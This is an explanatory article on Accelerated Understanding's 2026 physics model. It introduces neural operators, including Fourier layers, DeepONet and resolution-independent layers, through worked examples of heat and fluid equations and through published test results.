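# Accelerated Understanding's physics model: neural operators and the five-trillion-data-point test

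## The August 2026 launch and the problem the model is built for

Accelerated Understanding Inc is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence for physics. On 25 August 2026 its founders, Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, unveiled a model that predicts how physical phenomena unfold in space and time. Anandkumar is a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and Jenik is an engineer who works on AI computing infrastructure. Dastin reported in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, the Reuters story that accompanied the launch, that in tests the model handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, or one input processed as a whole. Dastin put that at about five million times what Anthropic's and Google's flagship models can typically take in.

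The model uses neural operators, a technique that Anandkumar helped pioneer, instead of the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. A neural operator is a neural network that maps one function to another. For instance, it can map the temperature everywhere in an object now to the temperature everywhere in it a minute later. The founders intend to sell to businesses first, and they see uses in chip design, energy, robotics and extreme weather forecasting.

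Their case for such a model begins with the argument in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (Anandkumar, 2026) that science has plenty of ideas, but testing them is slow and expensive. If a language model proposes a thousand new materials, someone still has to make and measure them. An accurate simulation of the physics would let researchers discard most of the candidates before any lab work. Engineers have relied on simulation programs for decades, but these programs are too slow for many problems, and the example of a metal rod shows why.

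### Heat in a rod: equations, grids and solvers

Suppose someone heats one end of a rod and then takes the flame away. The temperature, u, depends on the position along the rod, x, and on the time, t. The heat equation governs how it changes:

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at one spot changes. The right side measures how sharply the temperature profile bends at that spot. A spot hotter than the average of the material on either side of it has a negative bend and cools, while a colder spot warms. If the temperature falls in a straight line from one end of the rod to the other, the profile has no bend and holds steady, even though heat is still flowing. The constant α measures how quickly the material evens out differences in temperature, and it is much larger for copper than for glass.

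This is a partial differential equation (PDE), an equation that relates how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. To predict what happens to a particular rod, one also needs the starting temperature at every position and a rule for the two ends, such as "the left end stays in ice water". Other PDEs describe the flow of air and water, the bending of materials and the behavior of electric and magnetic fields. PDEs tend to be short but difficult to solve. Mathematicians can write down an exact solution for a simple rod, but not for the air around a truck or the heat inside a chip with billions of transistors.

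For those cases engineers use a numerical solver, a program that computes an approximate solution step by step. It first replaces the continuous rod with a grid, a finite set of points at which to record the temperature. A one-metre rod with a point every centimetre has 101 of them. The spacing of the points is the resolution of the grid. The solver then moves time forward in small jumps, and at each jump it updates every point from the values at its neighbors. The simplest rule for the rod is

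new u = u + r × (left neighbor + right neighbor − 2u)

where r equals α times the time step, divided by the square of the grid spacing. Take a point at 50 degrees whose neighbors are at 20 and 40, and let r be 0.25. The bracket comes to 20 + 40 − 100 = −40, a quarter of that is −10, and the point cools to 40 degrees. The solver does this sum for all the points, then starts again for the next instant, and carries on until it reaches the time of interest. Industrial solvers use more elaborate rules, and often an irregular mesh that hugs the shape of a part, but the pattern of local updates over many small steps is much the same.

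### Why fine grids cost so much

A grid stores values only at its points. A grid with ten-centimetre spacing can't represent a swirl of air one centimetre wide, and if small swirls affect the large ones, as they do in turbulent flow, the whole solution becomes increasingly inaccurate. A finer grid addresses this, but in three dimensions the amount of computation grows quickly. A cube with 100 points along each edge has a million points. Halving the spacing puts about 200 along each edge, for a total of about eight million.

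The time step usually has to shrink as well. In simulations of flowing air or travelling waves, a common kind of solver becomes unstable if a disturbance can cross much more than one grid cell in one step. Halving the grid spacing therefore also halves the time step and doubles the number of steps, so the total work increases about 16-fold. Making the grid ten times finer multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the work by about 10,000.

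Halving the spacing adds even more work for heat, at least with the simple rule above. Because r contains the square of the spacing, halving the spacing while keeping the same time step raises r from 0.25 to 1. With the same three temperatures, the middle point then drops from 50 degrees to 10, colder than either neighbor, which real heat flow could never produce. The rule is stable only while r is no more than one half. Keeping r at 0.25 requires a time step one quarter as long, and the work in three dimensions rises 32-fold. More sophisticated solvers avoid this limit by solving for all the points at once, but each step takes more computation.

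Anandkumar's essay includes examples of how far out of reach exact answers can be. Today's global climate models use grids too coarse to resolve clouds, the largest source of uncertainty in climate projections, and resolving them with current methods would take several orders of magnitude more computing power than exists. Schrödinger's equation is the PDE for the behavior of matter at the smallest scales, and solving it exactly for a molecule of about a hundred electrons would take longer than the age of the universe. Each electron adds three dimensions to the problem, so a grid for a hundred electrons would need three hundred dimensions, and halving its spacing would multiply the number of points by 2 to the power of 300. Such a grid would be unmanageable even for a model that could accept far more than five trillion data points.

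Scientists have long used approximations to reduce the computing required. In fluid dynamics, for example, large eddy simulation computes the big swirls on a coarse grid and replaces the small ones with a formula. Anandkumar objects that choosing the right approximation takes deep expertise, and that even the approximate calculation often requires too much computing.

### Surrogates

A surrogate is a trained model that replaces a numerical solver and takes less compute to run. To build one for the rod, an engineer would run the solver from many different starting temperature profiles, store each with the profile the solver computed for one minute later, and train a neural network to produce the second from the first. The trained network computes the later profile in one pass, without the solver's thousands of small steps.

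The surrogate requires a lot of computing before it saves any. If the solver takes a day per run and training needs 500 runs, generating the training data takes 500 days of computing before the surrogate can make its first prediction. That makes little sense for someone with one design to check, but a great deal of sense for someone who wants to compare 50,000 designs or rerun a weather forecast hundreds of times from slightly different starting conditions.

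A surrogate is usually dependable only near the examples it learned from. A network trained on copper rods with smooth temperature profiles may fail badly on a glass rod with a sudden temperature jump in the middle, and the failure may not be visible in its output. Anandkumar describes data-driven AI in general as prone to overconfidence outside its training data. In her essay, she contrasts the "narrow surrogate limited to its training regime" with a model that captures physics more broadly, the kind the company is trying to build. She told Dastin that one AI could handle any physics query from businesses, replacing a separate, brittle mathematical model for each. Researchers call this a physics foundation model, meaning one model trained on many kinds of physical system that users can apply or adapt to new ones. Probably the most important question about this product is whether that breadth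 removes the weakness outside the training data or only widens the range in which the model is dependable, and answering it requires testing.

### Tokens, Transformers and context length

The founders could have tried to build that broad model from the same parts as a language model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Nearly all leading language models have used some version of the Transformer since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Its central operation, attention, compares tokens to find which are relevant to each other, so it can connect a pronoun near the end of a page to a name near the top. In its basic form, attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons, and a million tokens give about a trillion pairs. A model's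 context length is the amount of input it can handle in one pass. Dastin's ratio of five million to one implies a context length of about a million tokens for the flagship language models.

The natural unit for a physics model is a data point, a single value recorded at one place and time, such as a temperature. A data point carries far less meaning than a word, and a simulation contains far more data points than a book contains words. A grid with 1,000 points in each of the three spatial dimensions, followed over 1,000 instants, holds a trillion values of a single quantity. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, published as *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, Anandkumar said that industrial problems begin around this scale, with contexts of "hundreds of billions to even a trillion". She said that "all of the world's compute will not be enough" for a Transformer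 at that size.

This is hard to dispute for plain attention over raw data points, since a trillion points would give about a trillion trillion pairs. Developers of image and video models avoid the problem by bundling neighboring pixels into patches and treating each patch as one token, which makes the input much shorter but risks blurring what happens inside a patch. The blurring is often harmless in a film, but the overheating spot that an engineer is looking for in a chip might be smaller than the patch. The argument against the Transformer therefore depends on how much fine detail the customer needs, and a patched Transformer could well be good enough for some uses.

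Anandkumar's second objection concerns resolution. In her essay, she faults Transformers and other standard networks for assuming inputs and outputs of a fixed size. Chatbots accept questions of different lengths, so the point is clearer in Caltech's *Extending AI architectures to address continuous scientific problems*, which contrasts the isolated points of language and images, such as words or a fixed set of pixels, with the continuous functions that describe a system like the atmosphere. Temperature exists at every position in the rod, and the engineer chooses the grid of points at which to record it. A network trained on points a centimetre apart may go wrong when they are half a centimetre apart, although the rod is the same. Neural operators are a response to this problem, since their definition requires the same weights to work on grids of different resolution.

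Transformers and neural operators are less opposed than the launch coverage suggests. Anandkumar's essay lists a "Transformer Neural Operator" as one type of neural operator, alongside versions that use graphs or split their input into waves, and includes attention among the ways to build one. Dastin's report that the company dispensed with the Transformer therefore narrows down the architecture but doesn't show which kind of neural operator the company chose.

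### What is public about the model

As of early December 2026, the company appears to have published no technical report on the model. Most of what outsiders know comes from three interviews. Dastin's story is the source for the launch, the five-trillion-data-point test, the use of neural operators and the focus on business customers. Dastin also reports that computing providers supplied the hardware clusters on which the company developed and runs the model. Anandkumar would not name the providers or discuss funding.

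The founders gave more engineering detail in a joint interview with Latent Space. Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, a machine-made summary of that interview, lists several figures that Dastin's story lacks. It says the model has up to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. It gives a context length of a trillion during training and five trillion only at inference, when the finished model is answering a query. The input covers three dimensions of space plus time, and single samples are so large that the company had to build its own system for splitting them across many processors, known as sharding. The training combines data from numerical solvers with checks against the governing equations. The five-trillion figure matches Dastin's story, but an automatic summary can garble a number or lose a qualification, so the trillion-parameter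 figure in particular deserves some caution.

Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026), published in late October, repeated the five-trillion figure and dated the company's start to early 2024. Its main news was Anandkumar's statement that the company was already working on new designs with chip makers, whose names she withheld. The article also mentions a medical catheter that cut bacterial contamination a hundredfold and a weather model that forecasting agencies have adopted. Both results also appear in her essay, which came out months before the launch and credits the weather model to a team from Nvidia, Caltech, Berkeley and other universities. They are evidence that neural operators can work in practice, but neither is a test of the model the company unveiled in August.

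Neither Dastin nor Business Standard reported what physical system the model simulated in the five-trillion-data-point test, how the five trillion values were divided between input and output, how many processors the run needed or how long it took. They also gave no error figure, which is how engineers normally judge a surrogate. It would show how far the model's prediction was from a trusted solver's answer, or from a measurement, on the same problem.

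## How a neural operator computes

An ordinary neural network maps one list of numbers to another. For the one-metre rod with a point every centimetre, the input is a list of 101 temperatures. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear rule to every entry of the result. Entry i of the output is

new vᵢ = σ(Wᵢ₁v₁ + Wᵢ₂v₂ + … + Wᵢₙvₙ), with n = 101

The weight Wᵢⱼ sets how strongly the temperature at point j affects the result at point i, and training adjusts all 10,201 of these weights. The symbol σ stands for the nonlinear rule, or activation function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If an engineer records the same rod every half centimetre, the list grows to 201 entries and the layer needs 40,401 weights, but the trained table has no weights for the new points.

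A neural operator avoids this by attaching its weights to positions in the rod instead of places in the list. It replaces the table Wᵢⱼ with a function κ(x, y), called the kernel, which has a value for any two positions x and y. It also replaces the sum over points with an integral over the rod. A computer still approximates the integral by a sum over a grid, with each term scaled by the grid spacing, but a finer grid only brings the sum closer to the same integral.

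### The kernel and the general layer

The integral also suits the physics because it combines values from distant positions, which a layer must do to predict the later temperature profile in one pass. The heat equation is local, meaning that the temperature at a point responds only to its immediate surroundings, but over a minute, heat from one part of the rod spreads to all the rest.

In some problems the correct kernel is known exactly. Suppose both ends of the rod stay in ice water while small heaters along it supply heat f(y) at each position y. Eventually the temperature settles into a steady profile. In units where the rod's length and conductivity are both one, that profile is

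u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy, where G(x, y) = min(x, y) − xy

G is the Green's function of the problem, which gives the temperature at x produced by a single unit heater at y. A heater in the middle of the rod warms the middle by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and the point a quarter of the way along by 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Operator*, trained a single kernel layer on 1,000 solved examples of this problem without giving it the formula. Its relative error on new examples was about one part in ten million, and the learned kernel closely matched G. Since G is correct for any arrangement of heaters, they argue that such a network should also work for inputs unlike its training data, such as heating that jumps suddenly from one value to another. This is about as favorable a case as one could choose, because the layer had exactly the form of the true solution. Most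 equations have no such formula, and for those a neural operator stacks several layers of the more general form

v_next(x) = σ( W v(x) + ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy )

Here x is the position at which the layer computes its output, and y runs over every position in the object. The layer's input at y, v(y), is usually a short list of numbers, called channels, because a single temperature would limit what the network can represent. With 64 channels, W is a 64 × 64 matrix that mixes the channels at one position, and it is the same at every position. The kernel value κ(x, y) is also a 64 × 64 matrix, and it sets what the channels at y contribute to the channels at x. The integral adds up those contributions over the whole object. The function σ acts on each channel separately, and the result, v_next, is the input to the next layer. Most versions also add a bias, a learned constant for each channel.

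Computing the integral directly takes a lot of computation because every point needs a contribution from every other. A grid of 8,192 points has about 67 million pairs. Kovachki and colleagues describe four ways to reduce the computation. A graph neural operator uses only nearby points or a random sample of them. A low-rank operator builds the kernel from a few products of simpler functions. A multipole operator treats close pairs in detail and distant ones coarsely. A Fourier neural operator represents functions as sums of waves.

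The same paper proves that attention is a special case of a kernel layer. In attention, the kernel depends on the values v(x) and v(y) instead of the positions x and y, and the integral becomes a sum over tokens. Anandkumar can therefore list the Transformer as a type of neural operator.

### The Fourier layer

*Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version. In this version, the kernel depends only on the difference x − y, so one position affects another in the same way wherever the pair is, and the integral becomes a convolution.

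A convolution is simple to compute with waves. Any reasonably smooth profile around a ring is a sum of sine and cosine waves, where wave k completes k cycles in one trip around. The Fourier transform finds the height of each wave. By the convolution theorem, convolving the profile with a kernel multiplies each wave by a fixed number. The Fourier layer learns those numbers directly, without computing the kernel. Li and colleagues used 64 channels, 16 waves and four layers in their one-dimensional tests.

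1. A small network lifts the input at each point to 64 channels. The input is usually the physical quantity together with the position x.
2. The Fourier transform splits each channel into waves. It describes each wave by a complex number, which records both its height and how far it is shifted along the ring.
3. The layer keeps the 16 longest waves and discards the rest.
4. For each wave k that it keeps, the layer multiplies the 64 complex numbers by a learned 64 × 64 matrix of complex weights, R(k). Multiplying by a complex number can stretch or shrink a wave and slide it sideways, and the matrix also mixes the channels.
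5. The inverse Fourier transform turns the waves back into values at the grid points.
6. The layer adds W v(x), which it computes separately at each point from its original input.
7. The activation function σ acts on every value, and steps 2 to 7 repeat for each further layer.
8. After the last layer, a second small network projects the 64 channels at each point to the output, such as a temperature.

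In symbols, with F for the Fourier transform, one layer is

v_next = σ( W v + F⁻¹( R · F v ) )

The matrices R hold 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 complex weights per layer, on a grid of 256 points or 8,192.

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) gives three reasons for working with waves. First, each wave spans the whole domain, so one layer can carry information between any two points. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, process small neighborhoods and need many layers to do the same. Second, the fast Fourier transform is quick, taking on the order of n log n operations for n points. For a grid of 8,192 points, that is roughly 100,000 operations, compared with 67 million if every pair of points is handled separately. Third, waves separate a solution by scale, with long waves carrying coarse features and short waves carrying fine ones,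 which helps a network learn both.

The fast transform needs evenly spaced points, so it can't run directly on an irregular mesh. One remedy is to place the object inside a rectangular box and fill the empty space with zeros. The transform's waves also repeat after one trip around a ring, but the two ends of a straight rod can have different temperatures. Li and colleagues say the W term, which bypasses the waves, handles such ends, and their tests include problems with mismatched ends.

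### A worked example: heat in a ring

In this example, the rod is bent into a ring of circumference 2π, so x runs from 0 to 2π and then starts again at 0. With α set to 0.1, the task is to predict the temperature at time 1 from the temperature at time 0.

The second derivative of sin kx is −k² sin kx, which is the same wave upside down and k² times as tall. The heat equation therefore keeps the shape of each wave and shrinks its height at a rate of 0.1k². By time 1 it has multiplied wave k by exp(−0.1k²). Take the starting profile

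sin x + 0.5 sin 3x

The factor for wave 1 is exp(−0.1), or 0.905. The factor for wave 3 is exp(−0.9), or 0.407, which reduces its height from 0.5 to 0.203. The profile at time 1 is therefore about

0.905 sin x + 0.203 sin 3x

At x = π/2 the temperature rises from 0.5 to about 0.70, because that spot began as a dip between two warmer humps.

A single Fourier layer can do this calculation exactly, with one channel, R(k) = exp(−0.1k²), W = 0 and no activation function. Discarding the short waves changes almost nothing, since wave 17 would keep less than a trillionth of its height. The multipliers are the same whether the profile is sampled at 64 points or 1,024, as long as the grid is fine enough to represent its waves correctly. The simple solver rule for the rod, however, needs more time steps on a finer grid to stay within its stability limit, at least 21 on 64 points and about 5,300 on 1,024.

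A network has to learn the multipliers from examples. Every training pair gives the ratio of later height to starting height for each wave it contains, so a few varied profiles would be enough to determine all the multipliers. But if no training profile contained wave 7, the data wouldn't determine its multiplier, and the network's treatment of that wave would be arbitrary. This is a simple example of why a surrogate is unreliable outside its training data. The multipliers also apply to only one material and one time span. If α were 0.2, the correct multiplier for wave 3 would be 0.165 instead of 0.407. A network meant for several materials needs α as an additional input and has to change how it treats the waves depending on α, which fixed multipliers alone can't do.

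### What the nonlinearity adds

In the heat equation each wave fades without affecting the others. Most equations of interest to engineers mix their waves. A standard test case is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of a flowing fluid in which u is the velocity:

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x² − u ∂u/∂x

The new term describes fluid carrying itself along, so that fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead and the profile steepens. Here α is the viscosity. Kovachki and colleagues tested a version with a viscosity of 0.1, a ring of circumference 2π and a time span of 1, so it differs from the heat example only by the new term.

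If the starting velocity is sin x alone, the new term is −sin x cos x, which equals −½ sin 2x, so wave 2 begins to grow. No multiplier can produce this, because wave 2 has an amplitude of zero at the start. Doubling the starting velocity also quadruples the rate at which wave 2 appears, so the response isn't proportional to the input. Stacking more Fourier layers without an activation function doesn't help, because multiplying by one set of weights and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

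The activation function can create new waves because it acts on the values at each point, where the waves are already added together. For example, applying ReLU to sin x cuts off the lower half of the wave, which adds waves 2, 4, 6 and so on. A network that keeps only a few waves per layer can therefore produce finer detail in its output. In a fluid-flow example from Li and colleagues, cutting the true solution off at 20 waves causes an error of about 2 percent, but their network, with 12 waves per direction, came within 1 percent.

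*On universal approximation and error bounds for Fourier Neural Operators* (Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mishra, 2021) explains more precisely why this combination suits PDEs. A pseudo-spectral solver, a conventional program common in fluid dynamics, switches between waves and grid points at every time step. It computes slopes with waves, because taking the slope of wave k means multiplying its complex number by ik, where i is the square root of −1. It computes products, such as u times its slope, at the grid points. A Fourier layer can compute the slope exactly, and pointwise layers with an activation function can approximate the product, so a stack of layers could imitate the solver one time step after another. That proves an efficient network exists, but a trained network with only four layers has probably found another way to reach the answer.

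### The 2020 paper and its tests

Li and colleagues tested the Fourier neural operator on three equations. Unless noted otherwise, they trained each network on 1,000 solver runs and tested it on 200 others, using a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. They measured relative error, which is the overall size of the difference between the prediction and the solver output, divided by the overall size of the solver output.

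In the test on Burgers' equation, the Fourier operator predicted the velocity at time 1 from the velocity at time 0. Its error stayed between 1.4 and 1.6 percent on grids from 256 to 8,192 points, with separate training for each grid. A convolutional network's error grew from 9.6 to 32 percent over the same range. A year later, Kovachki and colleagues reported an error of only about 0.2 percent for the Fourier operator on this problem, and 0.07 percent with a smoother activation function than ReLU. They left out batch normalization, which rescales values between layers, and that omission may account for some of the improvement.

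The second test, Darcy flow, models water seeping through ground made of random patches of two materials. The input is a map of how easily water passes through each spot, and the output is the water pressure. The equation is linear in the pressure, but the output does not depend linearly on the input. The Fourier operator's error was about 1 percent on every grid tested, up to 421 points along each side. The strongest competitor, a classical method that builds solutions from a small set of typical patterns, had an error of about 2.5 percent.

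The hardest test used the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid moving in two dimensions. The network received data from the first 10 units of time and had to predict the fluid's spin at each point on a 64 × 64 grid up to a later time. Lower viscosity makes the flow more chaotic, so the researchers shortened the prediction period as they lowered the viscosity. They built one version that predicts the next moment and feeds the result back in (a rollout), and another that predicts the whole period in one pass.

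| Viscosity | End time | Training runs | Fourier operator, rollout | Fourier operator, one pass | Best competing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.0001 | 30 | 1,000 | 15.6% | 19.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.0001 | 30 | 10,000 | 8.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 1,000 | 15.6% | 18.9% | 19.8% |

The Fourier operator had the lowest error in every row, but an error of 16 percent would be too large for many engineering decisions. Ten times as much training data roughly halved the error at the middle viscosity, and each additional example required another solver run. The problems were also small. Fifty snapshots of a 64 × 64 grid contain about 200,000 values, and the five trillion data points of the 2026 launch are roughly 24 million times as many.

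In the paper's most quoted result, the trained network took 0.005 seconds per prediction on a 256 × 256 grid, while the pseudo-spectral solver took 2.2 seconds on the same kind of hardware. The researchers then used both to estimate a fluid's starting state from 49 noisy measurements at a later time. This required 30,000 runs, which took two and a half minutes with the network and over 18 hours with the solver, and the two estimates were nearly identical. Generating the data and training the network had taken another 12 hours, so the network was faster overall even on its first use. The comparison does not show whether a coarser, faster solver run could have matched the network's accuracy.

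### What universal approximation guarantees

These tests cover three equations, and a company that wants to answer any physics query needs a method that can in principle represent many more. Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mishra proved a universal approximation theorem for the Fourier neural operator. For any continuous operator, any compact set of inputs and any error above zero, some Fourier neural operator matches the operator to within that error on every input in the set. An operator is continuous if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. A compact set is roughly one that finitely many examples can represent to within any chosen tolerance, such as all temperature profiles up to a given height and roughness.

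The proof reduces functions to lists of numbers. A smooth enough input is almost fully described by its longest waves, so one part of the network extracts the heights of those waves as a finite list. A second part maps this list to the heights of the output's waves, and a much older theorem shows that ordinary neural networks can do this to any accuracy. A third part turns the heights back into a function. Kovachki and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the general kernel layer.

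The theorem does not limit how large the network must be. In the worst case, the size grows faster than exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For example, suppose that an error of 10 percent requires 10 wave heights and an error of 1 percent requires 100. With all constants set to one, the width of the network in the proof rises from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰⁰. The second number is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could hold a network that wide.

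Physical equations need much smaller networks than the worst case, because a network can imitate an efficient solver. For three-dimensional Navier–Stokes flows, the same researchers showed that making the error ten times smaller requires a network at most about 70 times larger, ignoring slowly growing terms. The result assumes that the flow stays smooth throughout, and it includes a constant that depends on how rough the flow is and how long the prediction runs, so it offers little reassurance about strong turbulence.

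The theorem shows that good weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them or how many examples that would take. Kovachki and colleagues describe the error for a given number of parameters or training samples as an open problem that their theory doesn't address, so researchers measure it by experiment. On Darcy flow, they found errors of about 20 percent with a thousand parameters, 3.5 percent with ten thousand and 1.5 percent with a million. The last hundredfold increase in parameters cut the error by only a little more than half. We therefore can't work out the accuracy of the company's model from its reported trillion parameters. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy on inputs outside the set on which the network was meant to work.

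### DeepONet

The main alternative to the kernel layer is DeepONet, which Lu Lu, Pengzhan Jin and George Karniadakis proposed in 2019. It consists of two ordinary networks. The branch network takes the input function's values at a fixed set of sensor points and produces a list of coefficients. The trunk network takes a position x and produces a list of the same length. DeepONet computes its prediction at x by multiplying each coefficient by the corresponding trunk value and adding the results. In the heat example, the trunk could produce sin x and sin 3x, and the branch could produce 0.905 and 0.203.

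A DeepONet can give its answer at any position, but in its basic form it accepts input only at the original sensor points. A Fourier operator allows the number of points to vary but needs them to be evenly spaced. A DeepONet learns its trunk functions from data, and these may fit an irregularly shaped object better than the Fourier operator's waves do. The two designs are closely related mathematically. Kovachki and colleagues derive DeepONet as a special case of a neural operator. Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mishra show that the practical form of the Fourier operator can be seen as a special case of DeepONet.

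In 2021, Kovachki and colleagues, who developed the Fourier operator, tested it against a standard DeepONet. The DeepONet had errors of 6 to 9 percent on Burgers' equation and just under 5 percent on Darcy flow, several times those of the Fourier operator. They acknowledge that modified DeepONets reduce the errors to around 2 percent on both problems.

### The company's own layers

Accelerated Understanding does not appear to have published its layer design, so the model could use Fourier layers, attention, graph layers or a mixture.

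The Fourier layer is still a plausible component, since researchers continue to use it in much the same form, for example in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026). Anandkumar also has many other components to choose from. In *A Library for Learning Neural Operators* (2024), Kossaifi, Kovachki, Anandkumar and colleagues released open-source code from Nvidia and Caltech for building and training these models. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) sets out principles for converting existing network designs into neural operators, so a company could start from almost any successful architecture.

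The reported parameter count doesn't establish which architecture the model uses either. In a plain Fourier layer covering three dimensions of space plus time, the number of weights is the number of waves per direction to the fourth power, times the square of the number of channels. With 12 waves and 32 channels, the layer has about 21 million complex weights. With 100 of each, it has a trillion. A model with many attention layers could reach the same total.

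## Running one model at different resolutions

An engineer comparing fifty rough designs for a heat sink can use a coarse grid, because most of the designs will fail for obvious reasons, but the final design needs a fine one. The same conventional solver can run on either grid, though the fine run takes more computing. A company that wants to sell one model for both jobs needs the model to do the same. Neural operators accept either grid and return an answer, but researchers disagree about whether that answer is accurate on a grid the model never trained on.

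### Sums that approximate integrals

A kernel layer multiplies each point's term in its sum by a quadrature weight, which is the length of rod that the point represents. This weight is the grid spacing if the points are evenly spaced, and half the distance between the point's two neighbors if they are not.

Suppose the left half of a rod is at 0 degrees and the right half is at 100, with 10 sensors on the left and 30 on the right. The plain average of the readings is 75 degrees, but the rod's true average is 50. The weighted average is close to 50 because it weights each reading by the length of rod the sensor covers, which is three times as long on the left. Adding more sensors on the right would push the plain average toward 100 but leave the weighted average near 50.

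The output of a kernel layer with these weights also approaches a single function as the grid becomes finer, a property called discretization convergence. Kovachki and colleagues use it to split a neural operator's error into two parts. The discretization error is the difference between the network's output on a grid and its output on the continuous function. The approximation error is the difference between that continuous output and the true physics. A finer grid reduces only the discretization error, so a network with an approximation error of 5 percent will stay about 5 percent wrong however fine the grid is. A good numerical solver, by contrast, gets closer to the true solution as its grid is refined.

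### Convolutions with a shrinking reach

Ordinary convolutional networks lack these precautions, so their behavior depends on the grid spacing. A convolutional layer computes its output at each point from a fixed number of neighbors, say two on each side. On a grid with one-centimetre spacing, the layer reaches two centimetres each way. On a one-millimetre grid it reaches only two millimetres, so a heat source one centimetre away no longer affects the output. As the grid gets finer still, the layer eventually does little more than multiply each value by a constant.

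The size of the output can also change with the grid spacing. For example, a layer with the weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts the left neighbor's value from the right neighbor's. If the temperature along a rod rises by 10 degrees per centimetre, the layer returns 20 on a one-centimetre grid and 10 on a half-centimetre grid. Dividing by the distance between the two neighbors makes the layer return the slope, 10 degrees per centimetre, on both grids.

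### The conversion recipe

*Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, by Julius Berner, Miguel Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues at Nvidia and Caltech, gives a general method for such repairs. The designer identifies the operation on continuous functions that a layer approximates, then rewrites the layer to approximate that operation on any grid.

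| Layer | Problem on a new grid | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | The table of weights has a fixed size | Learn a function of two positions and add quadrature weights |
| Convolution | The physical reach changes | Fix the reach as a distance, or use a Fourier layer |
| Graph | Nearest neighbors move closer, and crowded regions count for too much | Use all points within a fixed radius and add quadrature weights |
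| Attention | Crowded regions count for too much | Add quadrature weights |
| Normalization | The average depends on where the points are | Use a weighted average |
| Encoder | It reads a fixed set of points | Compute coefficients from whatever points are available |
| Activation function | None, since it acts on each point separately | None |

The basic DeepONet has the encoder problem because its sensor points are fixed. Bahmani, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2024) propose a remedy in *A Resolution Independent Neural Operator*. Their method first learns a set of continuous basis functions from the data. For each new input, it finds the combination of basis functions that best fits the available measurements and passes the coefficients to the DeepONet. The measurements can be anywhere, but they must be dense enough to capture the input's finest features.

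Attention needs surprisingly little work. In the converted layer, the output at position y is

new v(y) = Σ K(xᵢ, y) c(xᵢ) Δᵢ / Σ K(xᵢ, y) Δᵢ

Here K(xᵢ, y) is a positive score for how relevant point xᵢ is to y, which the layer computes from the values at the two points. c(xᵢ) is the contribution of point xᵢ, and Δᵢ is its quadrature weight. If all the scores were equal, the layer would give 75 degrees for the rod with 40 sensors without the quadrature weights, and about 50 with them. On an evenly spaced grid every Δᵢ is the same, so the weights cancel and leave the ordinary attention formula. The standard layer therefore already qualifies on such grids, if each token carries its coordinates in space instead of its place in a sequence.

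A model can therefore be both a neural operator and a Transformer, because "neural operator" describes how a network behaves when the grid changes and "Transformer" describes which layers it contains.

The conversion doesn't reduce the computation attention needs, since the layer still compares every pair of points. Some versions avoid this with a simplified formula, so the work grows in proportion to the number of points. Grouping points into patches also reduces computation, but the physical size of the usual patches depends on the grid. A patch 16 points wide covers an eighth of the width of a 128-point grid and a sixteenth of a 256-point one. Designers can define patches by physical size instead, although Berner and colleagues warn that this needs enough points in each patch and may create jumps at the edges.

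### Spheres and irregular meshes

The Fourier layer's waves repeat in every direction. On a flat map of the Earth, this is right for longitude, but in latitude it would join the North Pole to the South Pole. A map grid also crowds its points near the poles. With one point per degree of longitude, adjacent points are 111 kilometres apart on the equator but only about two kilometres apart at 89 degrees north. In 2023 Boris Bonev and colleagues introduced the spherical Fourier neural operator, which replaces the sines and cosines with spherical harmonics, the equivalent wave patterns on a sphere. The layer otherwise works like a Fourier layer, but it treats all parts of the globe alike. They wanted stable simulations of the atmosphere. The weather model FourCastNet 3 also builds on spherical layers.

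Graph neural operators suit irregular meshes, such as the one around a car body. For each point, a layer finds all the other points within a fixed radius. A small network takes the positions of each pair and returns the kernel value, and the layer sums the results using quadrature weights. An ordinary graph network often uses a fixed number of nearest neighbors, so its reach shrinks on a finer mesh, just as a convolution's does. The fixed radius prevents that, but the computation grows quickly as the mesh gets finer. Halving the spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many points, each with eight times as many neighbors, so the number of pairs rises 64-fold. Some designs therefore use graph layers only to transfer values between the mesh and a regular grid, and run Fourier layers on the grid.

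### Tests on unfamiliar grids

Berner and colleagues tested the recipe on a two-dimensional fluid that starts at rest. Each network had to predict the fluid's spin at a later time from a map of the forces on it. The researchers trained the networks on 10,000 examples, nearly all at 128 × 128 points, and gave most networks about 63 million parameters to make the comparison fair.

The Fourier operator had about the same error on coarser and finer grids as on the training grid. OFormer, an attention-based neural operator, did too, but it ran out of memory on the finest grid. A U-Net, a type of convolutional network, did well only at 128 × 128. A vision Transformer with ordinary patches was slightly better than the U-Net on that grid but also got much worse on others. Training the U-Net on 64, 128 and 256 points per side together made it accurate at those three resolutions, but not at higher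 ones.

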